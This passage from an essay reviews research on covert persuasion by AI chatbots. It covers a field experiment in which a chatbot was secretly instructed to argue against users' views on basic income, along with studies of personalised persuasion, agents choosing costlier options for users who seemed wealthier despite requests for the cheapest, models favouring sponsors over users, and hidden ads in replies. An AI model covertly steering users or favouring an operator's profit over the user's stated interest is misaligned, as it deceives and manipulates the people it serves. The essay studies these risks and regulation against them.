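The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence on what happens outside such staged conversations. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic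 income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of those two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
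| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The covert effect is just distinguishable from zero on the full set of questions, but not on the single proposal. The researchers compare the covert effect to that of campaign advertisements on how much voters like a candidate. Open conversations are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

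The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up when people discuss jobs or money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had such a conversation. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and by the end 60% had had at least one.

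The rarity of the argument explains only part of the weak result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the group's average shift would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations. The actual average was 0.034, which implies a shift of about 0.07 among the people reached. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the argument heard it more than twice as often, but they were no more persuaded than the others.

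Those who did hear about basic income in a covert conversation heard little, with a median of 54 words in the sentences that named it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The instructions allowed the chatbot to raise the subject only once in a relevant conversation, and a second model deleted closing paragraphs that sounded forced.

Covert argument still had a commercial drawback. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They used it just as much during the study, but they were being paid to use it.

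### Why the results differ

Sabour's participants had to rank four unfamiliar, unnamed products straight away, whereas many voters already have some opinion about giving everybody money. An adviser has more room to influence a new choice. Velez and colleagues tried to reduce this difference by choosing an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they would expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue.

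How concentrated the persuasion is probably matters more. Sabour's advisers spent ten or more messages on the decision participants were about to make. The doctors had plenty of settled knowledge and still followed concentrated bad advice, while the open conversation about basic income changed political opinions considerably.

A side experiment by Velez and colleagues separates the effect of hiding a persuasive aim from the effect of scattering persuasion across passing remarks better than either main study does. Before the eight weeks began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some and to give others a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This single focused discussion, with its slant undisclosed, had about five times the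 effect of eight weeks of passing remarks.

It is also a reason for caution about the 21-point effect, which the researchers measured immediately after the open conversation. Some of that effect may have faded within weeks. People outside a study can also close the window when a chatbot lectures them.

A hidden aim is therefore most dangerous where a person brings the subject up and wants an answer. Few people do this with politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. A shift of 1 point, if real, could still decide a close election. People ask much more often what to buy or how to handle a quarrel, and the chatbot can then try to influence them without having to raise the subject itself.

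### What personal data add

Many people fear that a chatbot will use what it knows about them to persuade them. The study most often cited for this is *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated a topic online with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received details about the participant, such as age, gender, education and politics. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81% higher with GPT-4 when it had these details than with a human without them, so when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time (1.81/2.81). Without the details, GPT-4 did not clearly beat human opponents.

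Both results compare GPT-4 with people, so they do not establish that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal details than without them, even though only one result was clear. The interval around the 81% is also wide, from 26% to 161%.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than 1 percentage point to the persuasive effect on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions by up to 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In *AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*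 (2026), Hackenburg's group extended this work from opinions to behaviour.

The larger study gives a better estimate of the average effect. But age and party are crude information, and a chatbot that has read someone's messages for a year might tailor its arguments more effectively. Personal data may also matter more on subjects where opinions are harder to shift. Velez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tappin and colleagues in which both targeted and untargeted messages shifted opinions on basic income, but only targeted messages clearly shifted opinions on an immigration policy. Sabour's experiment cannot show whether personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive, because all three advisers, including the neutral one, had the participant's personality scores. The trials of personal advice also found that personal details made little or no difference to a chatbot's influence.

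Personal data can also change what an AI agent chooses for a user, without improving any argument. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 AI agents access to a user's inbox and profile and had them choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Across 325,000 runs, eight of the 13 systematically picked more expensive options for users who seemed wealthier, although the requests were identical. A more expensive option is not always worse, since a rich traveller may well want the better seat. But some agents picked more expensive options for these users even when they had asked for the cheapest, which is hard to defend.

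Nobody had told these agents to overcharge anyone, so the effect arose by default. Privacy settings did not reliably prevent it. Blocking financial details removed most of the gap, but blocking other details left it unchanged or widened it, by up to 40% for insurance, because the agents inferred wealth from the remaining details.

### Advertising in assistants

OpenAI brought commercial aims into ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, in early 2026, when it began showing advertisements. By August the advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service so far and that it was being extended to 89 countries. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but only those on the free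 version and the Go plan see advertisements, according to a Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告业务扩展至26个新国家和地区，已有逾10万广告商投放* (2026).

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a specially built language model that works out what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction among advertisers and places the resulting advertisement. Someone looking for running shoes may have just told the chatbot about a bad knee, a budget and a half-marathon in May, whereas a search engine might receive only the words "running shoes". The advertisement also arrives while the person is still deciding.

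Advertising in a chatbot is not a hidden aim if people can tell the advertisements from the advice. When OpenAI announced its plans in January 2026, it promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. The advertisements also help pay for a free service, and some will lead people to products they are glad to find. The difference may be harder to notice with Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI was testing in September. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as chatbots sponsored by a business, which people can talk to after clicking on an advertisement. A user who has spent ten minutes with a helpful assistant then moves to a similar-looking conversation with a chatbot sponsored by a seller.

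Research on models with conflicting instructions gives some reason to worry about what would happen without the promised separation. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when the best answer for the user conflicts with the company's interest, for instance when a sponsored product costs more but is otherwise equal. Most of the 23 models favoured the company, according to *Your AI Chatbot Would Rather Sell You Something Than Help You* (Intelligibberish, 2026), a blog post on the study. The researchers wrote the advertising instructions themselves, so the results show how models would behave if an operator gave them such instructions, not that ChatGPT's answers favour its advertisers.

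If an operator mixed advertisements into answers, many users would probably miss them. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot that could work product advertisements into its replies. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and preferred replies that contained hidden ones. OpenAI's format differs in that it labels advertisements. To test that format, researchers would have to ask people afterwards which of the products they remember were paid advertisements.

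### The European ban and the limits of disclosure

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Harm to someone other than the user counts. The ban applies whether distorting people's decisions is the system's aim or only its effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

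Most of these cases depend on the requirement of significant harm. A chatbot that secretly steered doctors towards dangerous treatments would clearly meet it. One that led a woman to spend an extra $104 on a fitness tracker probably would not, however deceptive it was. Covert political argument is hard to classify because a voter who changes her mind about basic income has suffered no obvious injury. The Act's preamble gives serious effects on health and financial interests as the main examples of harm, and states that lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation.

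Requiring significant harm makes sense for a ban with such large fines, because otherwise almost any sales pitch could end in court. But this means the Act protects people mainly from bad outcomes, and only incidentally from losing control of their decisions. European consumer law fits the tracker better, because it already treats disguised advertising as unfair and does not require significant harm.

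The AI Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, but users can't tell from this whose interests the chatbots serve. The disclosure may also have little effect on users. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred an AI's advice in 47% of dilemmas when they knew its source and in 53.7% when they did not. The experiments with flattering chatbots also suggested that disclosure has little effect.

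More specific warnings have had mixed results. In experiments with over 2,500 people, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the shift. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) says the study appeared in *Science Advances*. But Velez and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 whose titles report that a short lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against political persuasion, and that people are less persuaded by models they think are biased.

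Their open conversation shows that people can be influenced even when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. People rated that chatbot far more likely to be trying to persuade them than the one in a neutral chat, and it still moved them by 21 points. Disclosure was still useful, because they knew they were hearing one side and could weigh it accordingly. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, the chatbot therefore persuaded them without manipulating them. A label reading "this assistant earns a commission on the second tracker" would likewise inform the woman choosing between two trackers. She might still buy the second one, but she would know to ask about the subscription.

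Labels depend on the company's honesty, so outsiders need to check too. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it there. An auditor could send the same question every week and look for sudden changes, or send it from invented users with different incomes, much as Mireshghallah did. These checks would catch a new slant on basic income more easily than a slant shown to only a few users, because to find the latter an auditor has to guess which profiles to imitate.
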